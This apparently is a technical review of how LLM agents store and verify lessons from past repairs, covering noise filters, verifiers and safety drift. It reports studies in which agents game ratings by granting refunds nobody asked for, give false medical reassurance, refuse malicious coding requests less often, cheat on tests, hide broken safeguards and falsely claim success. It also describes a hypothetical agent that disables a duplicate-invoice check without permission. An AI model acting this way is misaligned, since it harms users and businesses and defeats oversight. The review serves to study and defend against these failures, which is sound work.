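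Checking a case against a second source before deleting it can also help. *Conservative Noise Filters* reports that popular filters delete many genuine cases, and proposes deleting a case only if a separate statistical classifier also mislabels it. Cummins tested a similar safeguard in procedures that combined two noise filters, RENN and BBNR, with a method for removing redundancy. When either filter could delete a case alone, the procedure deleted 90.06% of the cases and accuracy was 75.84%. When both filters had to flag a case, it deleted 83.49% and accuracy was 78.43%. Some of the extra accuracy may come from deleting fewer cases.

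Agreement between filters is weak evidence that a single exception is noise. A second classifier that learns from the same store has no other example of a repeated header, so it will probably also get d wrong. A more useful check comes from outside the store, such as the supplier's description of its file format or a person who knows the files. Sluban (2014) proposes letting a user guide a group of noise detectors, partly because an unusual case can be a discovery rather than an error.

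### Which to remove first, noise or redundancy

Condensed nearest neighbour is sensitive to noise, which is one reason to remove noise before redundant lessons. Another is that noise removal can delete the lessons that remain after the redundant ones are gone. If the agent has kept only a, d and e, each has a different label from its neighbours, so ENN would delete all three. BBNR would too, because each lesson helps to mislabel the other two and has no coverage set to prevent its deletion.

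Cummins tried both orders with three methods for removing redundancy. Two of them are relative coverage and Delany and Cunningham's cautious method. The third, iterative case filtering, deletes a case if more cases can solve it than it can solve. The accuracies, averaged over the 25 datasets, were:

| Redundancy method | Noise filter | Noise first (%) | Redundancy first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative coverage | RENN | 76.05 | 66.69 |
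| Relative coverage | BBNR | 77.01 | 73.53 |
| Iterative case filtering | RENN | 74.40 | 64.95 |
| Iterative case filtering | BBNR | 75.47 | 73.25 |
| Cautious method | RENN | 77.18 | 74.34 |
| Cautious method | BBNR | 78.76 | 79.11 |

When redundancy was removed first, accuracy was lower in five of the six pairs and only 0.35 points higher in the other. More cases were deleted in all six pairs. Accuracy fell most with RENN, which relies most heavily on neighbours that agree.

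The agent wrote e and f after two separate repairs, so each duplicate is also some evidence for the other. Before it deletes f, the agent should record on e that the same repair worked twice. Filtering out noise first would still delete d by neighbour vote, so the agent should rerun isolated lessons before it filters anything.

### Lessons written as text

Cummins notes that most work on maintaining case bases has used structured cases, with a fixed list of features. A language-model agent's lessons are unlabeled free text. A model could label them, but the choice of labels determines which lessons are removed as noise. If "read the day first" and "read the month first" both receive the label "date order", lessons that contradict a wrong lesson count as support for it. If each receives its own label, two correct lessons for different countries may cause each other to be removed.

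Racine and Yang worked on this problem for case bases written in ordinary English. According to Cummins, they used text-search techniques to find cases that described the same thing in different words, and lists of incompatible keywords to find cases that contradicted themselves. An agent could similarly flag a lesson that mentions both American files and day-first dates. This would catch some wrong descriptions but miss lesson g, which is wrong but doesn't contradict itself.

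The filters also work only if similar cases probably have the same solution. Embeddings don't guarantee this. Lessons that give opposite fixes for dates can look like duplicates, so a vote among nearby lessons may show only that they are about the same subject.

It is also harder to tell whether a lesson caused an agent's failure. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the labels of the retrieved cases determine the answer. A language model also draws on its training, its instructions and the results of its actions. It may ignore lesson g and load the refunds correctly, or fail for an unrelated reason. A lesson's liability set should therefore contain the tasks on which the agent fails more often with the lesson than without it.

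Measuring a lesson's effect on the success rate takes many runs. If a lesson lowers the success rate on a task from 90% to 70%, the agent needs about 60 runs with the lesson and 60 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A rerun that compares the loaded rows with the original file can expose g in one attempt, because it checks the repair directly.

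Errors in an agent's store also tend to multiply. Segata and colleagues studied random noise, where each wrong label arises independently and correct neighbours can usually outvote it. But if the agent applies lesson g to more files and stores each accepted result as a new lesson, g gains neighbours with the same mistake. An attacker could create the same effect by planting several matching lessons. A neighbour vote would then keep the wrong repair and might delete the first correct lesson about refunds as noise.

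## Verification: deciding whether a repair is good enough to store

Lesson g, which turns refunds into charges, got into the store because its test checked only that the file loaded. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much the choice of verifier matters over a long run of tasks. Their agents stored complete records of tasks and answers, whether or not a failure had come first, but an agent that has just made a repair also has to decide whether the result is good enough to store.

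### Weak and strong verifiers compared

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds, and a prediction counts as a success if its average distance from the correct path is below 2.5 metres. The third agent sorts network traffic from connected devices into 34 types, most of them attacks. The agents started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. For each task, they retrieved one to four records of similar tasks to use as worked examples.

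Each agent ran under four different rules for adding records:

- Fixed store: add nothing to the starting records.
- Store everything: add a record of every task.
- Model judge: add a record if a language model considers the result good.
- Strict check: add a record if the result agrees with the known answer.

Xiong and colleagues call the strict check human evaluation, but a program stood in for the person by comparing each result with the answer. The success rates, in per cent, were:

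| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Fixed store | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Model judge | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. All three did best with the strict check. The model judge helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver did worse when it stored the records its judge approved than when it stored nothing new.

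The sizes of the final stores show how lenient the judges were. EHRAgent's judge was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The agent answered about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly but added 1,781 records, so at least 1,031 of the new records (58%) were wrong. AgentDriver's judge approved a path if it led roughly towards the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. At least 240 of the 981 approved paths (24%) missed the 2.5-metre standard.

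### Experience-following and error propagation

A wrong record does damage because the agent tends to copy it. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, meaning that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembles the retrieved output. For EHRAgent, they measured the similarity of questions with embeddings and the similarity of programs with a plagiarism detector. As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches for each task, and their outputs became more similar to the stored ones. AgentDriver showed the same pattern with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

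This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence from AgentDriver by letting it retrieve the same records as before but replacing each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, so the errors in its own records had been lowering its success rate.

Error propagation occurs when a copied error passes the verifier and enters the store as a new record, which later tasks can copy. In the substitution test, the performance gap between using the agent's own records and using corrected ones widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the model judge. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones. The strict check still admitted paths up to 2.5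 metres off, so a verifier can apparently admit small errors if it keeps out large ones.

### Deletion by retrieval count and by past usefulness

An agent can also correct the verifier's mistakes later by deleting records that turn out badly. Xiong and colleagues tested two rules. Deletion by retrieval count removes a record i if the agent retrieved it at most α times between an earlier time t′ and the present time t:

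freq_t(i) − freq_t′(i) ≤ α

For EHRAgent, α was 0 and the period was 200 tasks, so a record had to serve as an example at least once in that period. Like other rules based on recent use, this puts rare lessons such as d at risk.

Deletion by past usefulness looks at the results of the tasks that retrieved the record. If Φ_m is the verifier's score for the m-th of those tasks, the rule removes the record when

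freq_t(i) ≥ n and (1 / freq_t(i)) × Σ Φ_m ≤ β

When scores are 0 or 1, the average equals the success rate that Memory Worth uses, so hard tasks count against a record here too. For EHRAgent, n was 5, and β was 0.7 with the strict check and 0.3 with the model judge. The strict version would delete a record after three successes in five retrievals, even though the agent's overall accuracy never reached 45%.

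The table gives each success rate in per cent, with the final number of records in brackets:

| Agent and verifier | No deletion | By count | By usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, strict | 38.9 (1,012) | 39.0 (302) | 42.7 (784) | 42.9 (248) |
| AgentDriver, strict | 50.9 (1,178) | 50.9 (467) | 51.8 (846) | 49.8 (323) |
| Intrusion, strict | 63.3 (860) | 61.8 (148) | 67.7 (755) | 63.5 (82) |
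| EHRAgent, judge | 31.4 (1,881) | 30.3 (379) | 32.0 (1,818) | 29.5 (377) |
| AgentDriver, judge | 37.0 (1,161) | 36.4 (426) | 34.0 (1,019) | 35.6 (372) |
| Intrusion, judge | 60.7 (1,083) | 59.6 (163) | 53.1 (1,115) | 53.8 (160) |

Deletion by count removed more than half of every store and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The effect of deletion by usefulness depended on the verifier. With the strict check, it raised EHRAgent's accuracy by nearly four points and the intrusion detector's by more than four. With the model judge, it lowered the intrusion detector's accuracy by more than seven points. That judge was given only the traffic data and the agent's answer, so it had no better information than the agent. Its errors could admit bad records to the store and later count against good ones.

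Xiong and colleagues print the combined rule as a product of the two conditions, where each condition is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. This formula deletes a record only when both conditions hold, so it should delete fewer records than either rule alone. But in all six rows, the reported stores are smaller than under either rule alone. The sizes fit a rule that deletes a record when either condition holds, so anyone who implements the printed formula should expect a much larger store than reported.

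### Misaligned experience replay

Deleting records by usefulness improved results even when the strict check had already kept out most wrong records. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to misaligned experience replay, in which a record looks relevant to new tasks but is a poor example for them. On EHRAgent, the deleted records matched new questions about as closely as the kept ones, but the agent's programs resembled those in the deleted records much less.

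Even when a record is correct, a repair that passed its own test may not transfer to another task. The verifier approves the repair without information about the tasks for which the agent will later retrieve it. The agent therefore needs evidence from later use as well as a good initial test, provided that its verifier is good enough to judge the later results.

### How many approved repairs are wrong

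A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong repair (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Let p be the share of attempted repairs that are correct, a the share of wrong repairs that the verifier accepts, and r the share of correct repairs that it rejects. The share of stored lessons that are wrong is then

(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − r)]

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a language-model verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on mathematics problems. If half of an agent's repairs were correct, 29% of the repairs this verifier approved would be wrong. If only one in five were correct, 62% of the approved repairs would be wrong. The same verifier therefore does more damage to a weak agent, and if the verifier's mistakes make the agent worse, the share of wrong repairs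 it approves rises further.

The review also cites a stricter verifier that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If one repair in five is correct, about 12% of the lessons it approves would be wrong. It would also reject many good lessons, but the agent can often work those out again. A wrong lesson affects every task that retrieves it, so a verifier that decides what to store should usually favour rejection.

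Asking several models to vote helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* found that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Known answers

MERIT, the database agent, relies on an evaluator that has the correct answer. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that many agents in practical use would have only error messages, incomplete tests or a user's delayed confirmation.

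Checking a correction against a known answer can show that it worked as a whole, but not that every change in it was necessary. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query corrected with three changes, which remove duplicate entries, inactive customers, and customers without orders. A later query may also list some customers twice, but for a question that asks for all customers, including inactive ones. If the agent stores the correction as a single lesson and applies all of it, the new query will leave out customers it should include.

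MIRA therefore separates a confirmed correction into its parts before storing anything:

1. A model edits the original wrong query until its result matches the result of the confirmed correction.
2. A program groups changes that depend on each other, such as a link to a new table and the columns taken from that table.
3. The program reverses one group at a time and leaves the others in place. A model then uses the question and facts from the database to judge whether that group was necessary.
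4. Each necessary group becomes a separate lesson.

Before reusing a lesson, MIRA checks whether the new query contains the same error. In tests on 1,785 queries from three other systems, it corrected 261 wrong queries and broke 18 correct ones. Accuracy rose by 16.5 percentage points on BIRD and 8.8 on ScienceBenchmark. These results reflect both separating the changes and checking them before reuse.

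The data-import agent could use the same method. If its repair to a script changes both the date order and the handling of blank rows, it can reverse one change and rerun the test. If the result stays the same, that change doesn't belong in the lesson, unless the test is too weak to reveal its effect.

### Tests

Software bugs rarely come with a known fix, so agents often write their own tests. The ExpeRepair system (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first writes a short program that reproduces the reported bug, then generates patches until one makes the bug disappear. Mu and colleagues found that such tests were often too narrow because they covered only the symptoms in the bug report. The system therefore writes more tests for unusual inputs, revises the patch, and has a language model choose the final version.

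ExpeRepair stores a patch as a successful example if it passes the original reproduction test, and a language model decides whether that test reproduces the bug. This is a lower standard than the system applies to its final answer, so it can store a patch as a success even if it would reject that patch as the answer.

The store contains examples of earlier attempts, including failed attempts with their corrections, and up to 15 general insights. Mu and colleagues tested both kinds of memory on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs and other issues from Python projects. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system resolved 48.3% of the issues with both kinds, 47.0% with examples only, 44.7% with insights only and 42.3% with neither. Most of the improvement came from the examples. Adding the insights to the examples resolved four more issues, a difference that could be due to chance.

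Memory also improved the tests. People who checked the reproduction programs found that 57.7% of those written without memory correctly reproduced the bug, compared with 78.7% of those written with it. An agent can therefore learn to verify better, for example by reusing a test setup that worked before. But more than a fifth of the tests written with memory still failed to reproduce the bug, and Mu and colleagues did not measure how the system would perform if it stored only patches that passed the wider tests.

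### People

A person can notice errors that no test covers. Someone in the accounts department would see that a refund had become a charge, even if the file had loaded without an error. But people check only some of the results, and often much later, so the agent should mark a lesson as unconfirmed until someone has checked the result, as Aamodt and Plaza suggested for slow medical outcomes. People also judge only what they can see, so a user who is happy with the loaded file may approve a repair that skipped a safeguard.

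### Self-judgement

When no better verifier is available, an agent can rely on a language model's opinion, which may be its own. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined how often agents report success after failing. In simulated customer service, they did so in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the outcome independently. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

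Other models were poor at detecting these false claims. Advani tested five models as judges with several kinds of instructions, and measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even when given the task's full requirements. Judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple word-count classifier trained on known outcomes reached 83% on new tasks, so an agent with some reliable labels may do better by training a small detector than by using a large model as a judge.

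An agent that judges its own attempts can still build a useful store. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model labels each attempt as a success or a failure and then writes general strategies from it. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the store raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, even though the judge's labels were correct only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate changed little, although perfect labels gave the best result.

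This seems to conflict with the damage that model judges did to AgentDriver. The form of the lessons likely explains part of the difference. AgentDriver retrieved a complete path that it could copy, while ReasoningBank's agent read general advice, such as checking every page of results, which may be sound even if it came from a failed attempt. The simulated judges also made random errors, whereas a real judge may approve the same mistake repeatedly. Finally, the shopping test had only 187 tasks, compared with AgentDriver's 2,000, so errors had far less time to spread.

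An agent can also store the verifier's uncertainty with the lesson. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each attempt from 1 to 5 on whether it completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, averages them, and activates a lesson only if the average is at least 0.70 and a separate measure of confidence is at least 0.60. It checks uncertain cases twice more, once for evidence and once for possible harm. Other lessons stay provisional, become warnings or are rejected.

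In one example, an agent edited the first row of a sorted table without checking that it was the right one. The website confirmed the edit, but the verifier gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average about 0.44 on the new scale. MemGuard stored a provisional warning to check a row's identity after sorting.

The score stays with the lesson and later affects retrieval, the handling of contradictions and archiving. On WebArena with the model Qwen-3.5-Plus, the agent succeeded on 44.2% of tasks without memory, 52.0% when it used the verifier only as a one-time filter, and 58.4% with the full system. The full system also merged duplicates and archived old lessons, so the last gain doesn't come from the scores alone. Measured against the official results of about 52,000 attempts, the verifier's false-positive rate was 9.3%. In a smaller audit, it wrongly accepted 60 attempts, and later checks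 stopped 38 of them from becoming active lessons.

### Admission scores

Some systems combine the verifier's verdict with other reasons to store an item. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe A-MAC, which decides what to remember from conversations. It gives each candidate m a weighted score:

S(m) = w₁U(m) + w₂C(m) + w₃N(m) + w₄R(m) + w₅T(m)

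U is a language model's estimate of future usefulness, C is confidence that the information is true, N is novelty, R is recency, and T depends on the type of information, with stable preferences scoring higher than passing moods. The weights add up to 1, and A-MAC learns them and the threshold from labeled examples.

On test data, A-MAC admitted 97.2% of the items worth keeping, but only 41.7% of the items it admitted were worth keeping. At the lowest threshold tested, it admitted 100 items, 36 of them worth keeping. At the best threshold, 0.55, it still admitted 83, including 34 of those 36. Such light filtering may suit a conversation, where an unnecessary fact mostly takes up space, but a store of repairs needs a much stricter filter.

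A weighted sum is also a poor way to verify repairs. With equal weights, a repair that scored 0 for correctness and 0.8 for everything else would total 0.64 and pass the threshold. An agent should instead require a repair to pass its test, then use the weighted sum to choose among the repairs that do.

A-MAC's confidence measure, C, would not catch lesson g either, because it measures how closely an item's wording matches the conversation. The log of the failed import shows that the agent removed the minus signs and that the file then loaded, so a lesson that repeats this would score high. Removing C from the formula barely changed A-MAC's results, whereas removing T, the type of information, did the most harm.

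### Are failures worth storing?

An agent that stores everything also stores its failures, and Xiong and colleagues showed the danger of presenting those failures as ordinary examples. Several systems instead label failures as things to avoid, with mixed results.

When MERIT runs out of attempts, it stores the last change it tried as a failed direction, with a note that the change did not work for that query. Without these records, accuracy fell by 0.13 points on Spider and 0.09 on BIRD, less than the ordinary variation between runs. Vo and colleagues suggest that a failed repair adds little once the model has seen a relevant successful one.

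Written explanations of failures may be more useful. In the same experiments, a memory modelled on Reflexion, which stores comments on what went wrong, reached 51.2% on BIRD, nearly three points more than MERIT. The difference is statistically significant, although some of it may come from comments on the current query rather than on earlier ones. Repair with these comments also took almost twice as many model calls as with MERIT. On Spider, the Reflexion-style memory scored 68.4%, slightly below MERIT, but that difference could be due to chance.

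ReasoningBank also benefited from failures. Its success rate on the shopping tasks was 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to two systems designed for successful examples, Synapse rose from 40.6% to 41.7% and AWM fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. With 187 tasks, these changes amount to six more successes for ReasoningBank, two more for Synapse and four fewer for AWM, so the direction is more informative than the size. MemGuard, which phrases failures as checks to make before acting, lost 1.1 to 1.9 points on four benchmarks when it ran without those checks.

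Storing failures makes a verifier's false negatives more harmful. If the agent stores only successes, wrongly rejecting a repair loses one lesson. If it also stores failures, the same mistake produces a warning against a repair that works. The agent should therefore store a warning only when the evidence of failure is good, and the warning should record what the agent observed and under what conditions.

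Lesson g would make a useful warning once someone discovered the error. The agent could replace it with a note saying that removing minus signs lets the file load but turns refunds into charges, and that any repair to negative amounts must leave the file's total unchanged. The agent will probably think of the same shortcut the next time the database rejects a refund, and with the note it can check the total and see that the shortcut is wrong.

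## Safety drift: lessons that earn good ratings and worsen conduct

A stricter test would have kept lesson g out of the store, because its repair changed the data. Other harmful lessons pass even a strict test. Suppose the database holds back a supplier's file because two invoices look like duplicates, until someone in accounts confirms them. The data-import agent turns off the duplicate check, and the file loads at once. Every row matches the file, the two invoices turn out to be separate orders, and the user gives the agent the top rating. The agent stores lesson h, which is to turn off the check whenever it delays a file. Months later, a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the agent turns off the check, and the company pays both copies.

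The agent learned lesson h from a repair that worked and an honest rating, and nobody planted it, so it is neither noise nor poisoning. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for the wider problem of self-improving agents developing harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They found it in agents that changed their models, tools or workflows, and also in agents that changed only their memory.

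### A coding agent that refused less

One memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past runs. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed frozen. Over three rounds on 50 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the agent's success rate rose from 46% to 60%, so the lessons were good by the usual standard.

Shao and colleagues then gave the agent the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, which ask for malicious programs such as ransomware and spyware. Without the strategies it had stored from fixing ordinary bugs, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests. With the strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

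The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the strategies. Without memory, the prompt was a single sentence that called the model a helpful coding assistant. With memory, the prompt also told the model to use its past successes to help complete the current task. That instruction may itself have discouraged refusals, so the 45-point fall measures the combined effect of the strategies and the instruction.

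A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, changed in the same direction with a different memory system. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and its attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

### Learning to please the rater

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested what agents learn from stored ratings. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past interactions and their ratings, followed by a new request.

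In one service case, a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?" According to the record, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and policy explanations 2% of the time. One earlier customer had asked about returns, received a refund without requesting one, and rated the agent 99 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the new customer's latest order, citing the high success rate of refunds.

This is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task. The ratings recorded how pleased customers were but not what the refunds cost the shop. The memory then condensed the ratings into a success rate for each action, and the agent chose the action with the highest rate, regardless of what the customer had asked.

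In medicine, the harm falls on the user. The agent's record contained angry ratings from people it had sent to hospital for false alarms and high ratings from people it had reassured. When a user reported a bullet wound in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and deep breathing. Shao and colleagues point out that patients who suffer serious harm after false reassurance often cannot leave a rating, which makes reassurance look safer than it is.

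None of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response without memory. With memory, in a run that people also checked, unsafe responses ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, 90% of responses were unsafe in service, 80% in sales, 71% in medicine and 31% in finance.

These figures don't show how often such a memory would arise in practice, because the researchers wrote the records by hand and gave them extreme success rates. In the cases they print in full, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agent had both an instruction to seek high ratings and a record of how to get them.

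In a longer simulation, Shao and colleagues had an agent using Qwen2.5-72B start with an empty memory and build it up over 100 rounds of requests from simulated customers, who rated its replies. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test queries. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when the unsafe rate rose suddenly, so a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

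This was one run with ten test queries, so the timing means little. It is also unclear how realistic the ratings were. The only rater instructions in the paper for this simulation are for the sale of a drone, and they reserve high scores for a seller who lies about the product. If a similar rater scored the refund run, it rewarded misconduct far more than most customers would.

### Newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ratings test on 11 newer models. It shows that the result holds for other models, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same laboratory as the original paper and shares some of its authors. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe results across the 11 models. In the last column, the prompt also contained a safety instruction.

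| Scenario | No memory | Memory | Memory and safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The effect of memory is clearest in service, where GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe responses to ten out of ten. In sales, ten of the 11 models were unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, so memory accounts for only part of the final rate. Shao and colleagues suggest that models do better in finance because high stakes trigger their safety training. But the stakes in medicine are at least as high, and the unsafe rate there was twice that in finance.

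Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any scenario, with or without memory. Zero out of 40 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 7% on similar cases, but the result shows that a model can read a biased record without following it.

Other tests have found the problem in Claude models too. *The Memory Trap* (November 2026) tested mostly one model family. It used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. The stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more when they had memory. In other scenarios, a legitimate repair to a test led agents to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. A request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led them to act on high-stakes tasks without checking first, which closely resembles lesson h.

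### Lesson content, prompt length and changing tasks

Memory makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt might weaken a model's caution whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from a different research group, tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They used two existing memory systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, which learned only from harmless tasks. With AWM, seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks, with increases of 2 to 14 percentage points, much smaller than the changes in SE-Agent. On harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

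To separate content from length, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons that ReasoningBank had retrieved and expanded the standing instructions by the same amount. The averages for the five models tested, in per cent, were:

| Harmful tasks | No lessons | Lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 41.2 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Household | 23.3 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

Almost all the increase therefore came from the lessons themselves. But the control may understate the effect of length, because GPT-4o wrote the extra text and could add constraints, which might have made the agents more careful. Unrelated text in the same position as the lessons would have been a cleaner comparison.

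The lessons mostly described how to complete tasks. Annotators examined cases where adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the lesson contained either a general procedure or an action, such as lighting a flame, that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons were consistently less safe than agents that retrieved one or three.

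In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson mainly corrected the output format. Before the lesson, the agent was safe in these cases because it couldn't produce a valid plan. Some of the measured drift is therefore a gain in the agent's ability to complete tasks, including harmful ones.

What an agent stores can also improve its conduct. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. Many popular posts were about security. Four models using one agent's rewritten instructions all fell for fewer of the 30 test attacks, which used hidden text on web pages. The largest drop in the share of successful attacks was from 53% to 33%.

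Comparing agents with and without memory gives stronger evidence of memory's effect on safety than observing a rise in unsafe behaviour over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents through a stream of emails and found that unsafe behaviour rose both with and without memory, because the emails had changed. The paper therefore recommends saving read-only copies of the memory store at different stages and testing each copy with the same requests.

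### The effect of the rating rule

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, harmless lessons made agents less safe even without biased ratings. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the added effect of such ratings. Nine models each answered three rounds of related requests, and each response went into the store. In one condition, simulated users also praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe responses that had some downside for them.

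Averaged across models, the unsafe rate without ratings rose from 75.9% in the first round to 79.8% in the third. With biased ratings, it rose from 75.4% to 87.8%, so the ratings added about eight points by the end. (The paper's text gives a first-round average of 71.6% with ratings, which doesn't match its detailed results and makes the rise look larger.) The rates were high from the start because Xie and colleagues had filled the stores with deliberately misleading entries, so the experiment is partly a test of poisoning.

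The three effects can't be added up because they come from different agents and tasks. The evidence suggests that prompt length matters little, that lessons about completing tasks do harm even without ratings, and that biased ratings make the harm worse. In the refund case, the last two effects can't be separated because the lesson consisted of past ratings.

### Reminders, corrections and stored refusals

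The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently. With this instruction, SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of what it had lost. Its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and it still solved 60% of the software problems. In the ratings test, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

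The instruction helped the newer models less, and its effects were uneven. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in service. Two other models gave unsafe responses in two more sales cases than before.

Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading entries, along with web search for the question-answering tasks. On those tasks, the two together reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-round unsafe rate under biased ratings from 80% to 30%, while a safety instruction alone reduced it only to 66%. On tasks that required using other software, where the agent had no web search, the correction tool reduced the rate from 85.5% to 74.7%. An agent can correct only the entries it recognises as misleading, and most models became worse at recognising them over the three rounds.

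An agent can also store examples of refusing harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that adding such examples largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Too many lessons about refusing can evidently bias an agent as much as too many about acting.

### Checks beyond success

A rule that keeps the most successful lessons will favour lesson h over a safer one. Suppose the store also contains a lesson to wait until accounts has confirmed the invoices. Users dislike the delay and rate only 35% of the tasks that use this lesson as successes, compared with 95% for lesson h. Under Simsek's boundaries for Memory Worth, the safer lesson is low-value and lesson h is high-value. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that selection by task performance gradually removes safety-critical memories. The agent then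 has no record that those constraints existed.

A storage rule therefore has to take into account how the agent achieved the result. The log for lesson h records that the agent changed a setting that belonged to the accounts department. A program could compare each repair with a list of actions that require permission, such as disabling a check, skipping a confirmation, spending money or sharing private data. It should reject any repair that took a listed action without permission, however high the repair's rating.

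The rule should also depend on who gave the rating and who bears any loss. A customer can judge whether a reply was polite, but the shop has to judge whether a refund was justified, because it pays for the refund. The agent should not use success rate to delete a lesson that sets a limit, such as waiting for accounts. Only the person responsible for the limit should be able to remove that lesson.

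These checks would miss the strategies that SE-Agent learned from fixing bugs, since ordinary bug fixes break no rule. Finding that kind of drift requires testing the whole store. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on every change before it goes live. The agent could add new lessons to a separate copy of the store, then run the same risky requests with each version, along with ordinary tasks to detect excessive refusals. Detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 280 risky requests per version, so it makes sense to test new lessons in batches. Lessons should stay out of use until their batch passes, because a single refund was enough to change the service agent's conduct between two tests.

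## Scope: where a correct lesson stops applying

Suppose an American supplier sends the data-import agent a file in which 03/04/2026 means 4 March. The agent retrieves lesson a, reads the day first and loads the date as 3 April. If every date in the file falls in the first twelve days of a month, all the rows load without an error. Lesson a is correct and breaks no rule, but this file is outside its scope, the conditions under which it applies. The original test could not have shown this, because it checked only the file the agent had just repaired.

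A repair can solve one task without improving the agent's memory for the next. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) measured the two effects separately.

### The same episode before and after repair

Zhang and Lin started with tasks that an agent had failed. A simulated user gave feedback for up to ten rounds, until the agent's work passed. This produced two memories of the same episode, one that stopped at the failure and one that included the accepted repair. The agent then attempted a different task, the target, with the failed version, with the repaired version, and with no memory of the episode.

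The experiment used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting workflows in which a program checks the results. Another 100 pairs came from APEX, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting work in which a language model judges the results against a list of criteria. The APEX pairs ran in two settings, one with the files from the earlier task and one with only text about it. ThinkingBox was the third setting, and each setting had eleven conditions, for a total of 3,300 runs.

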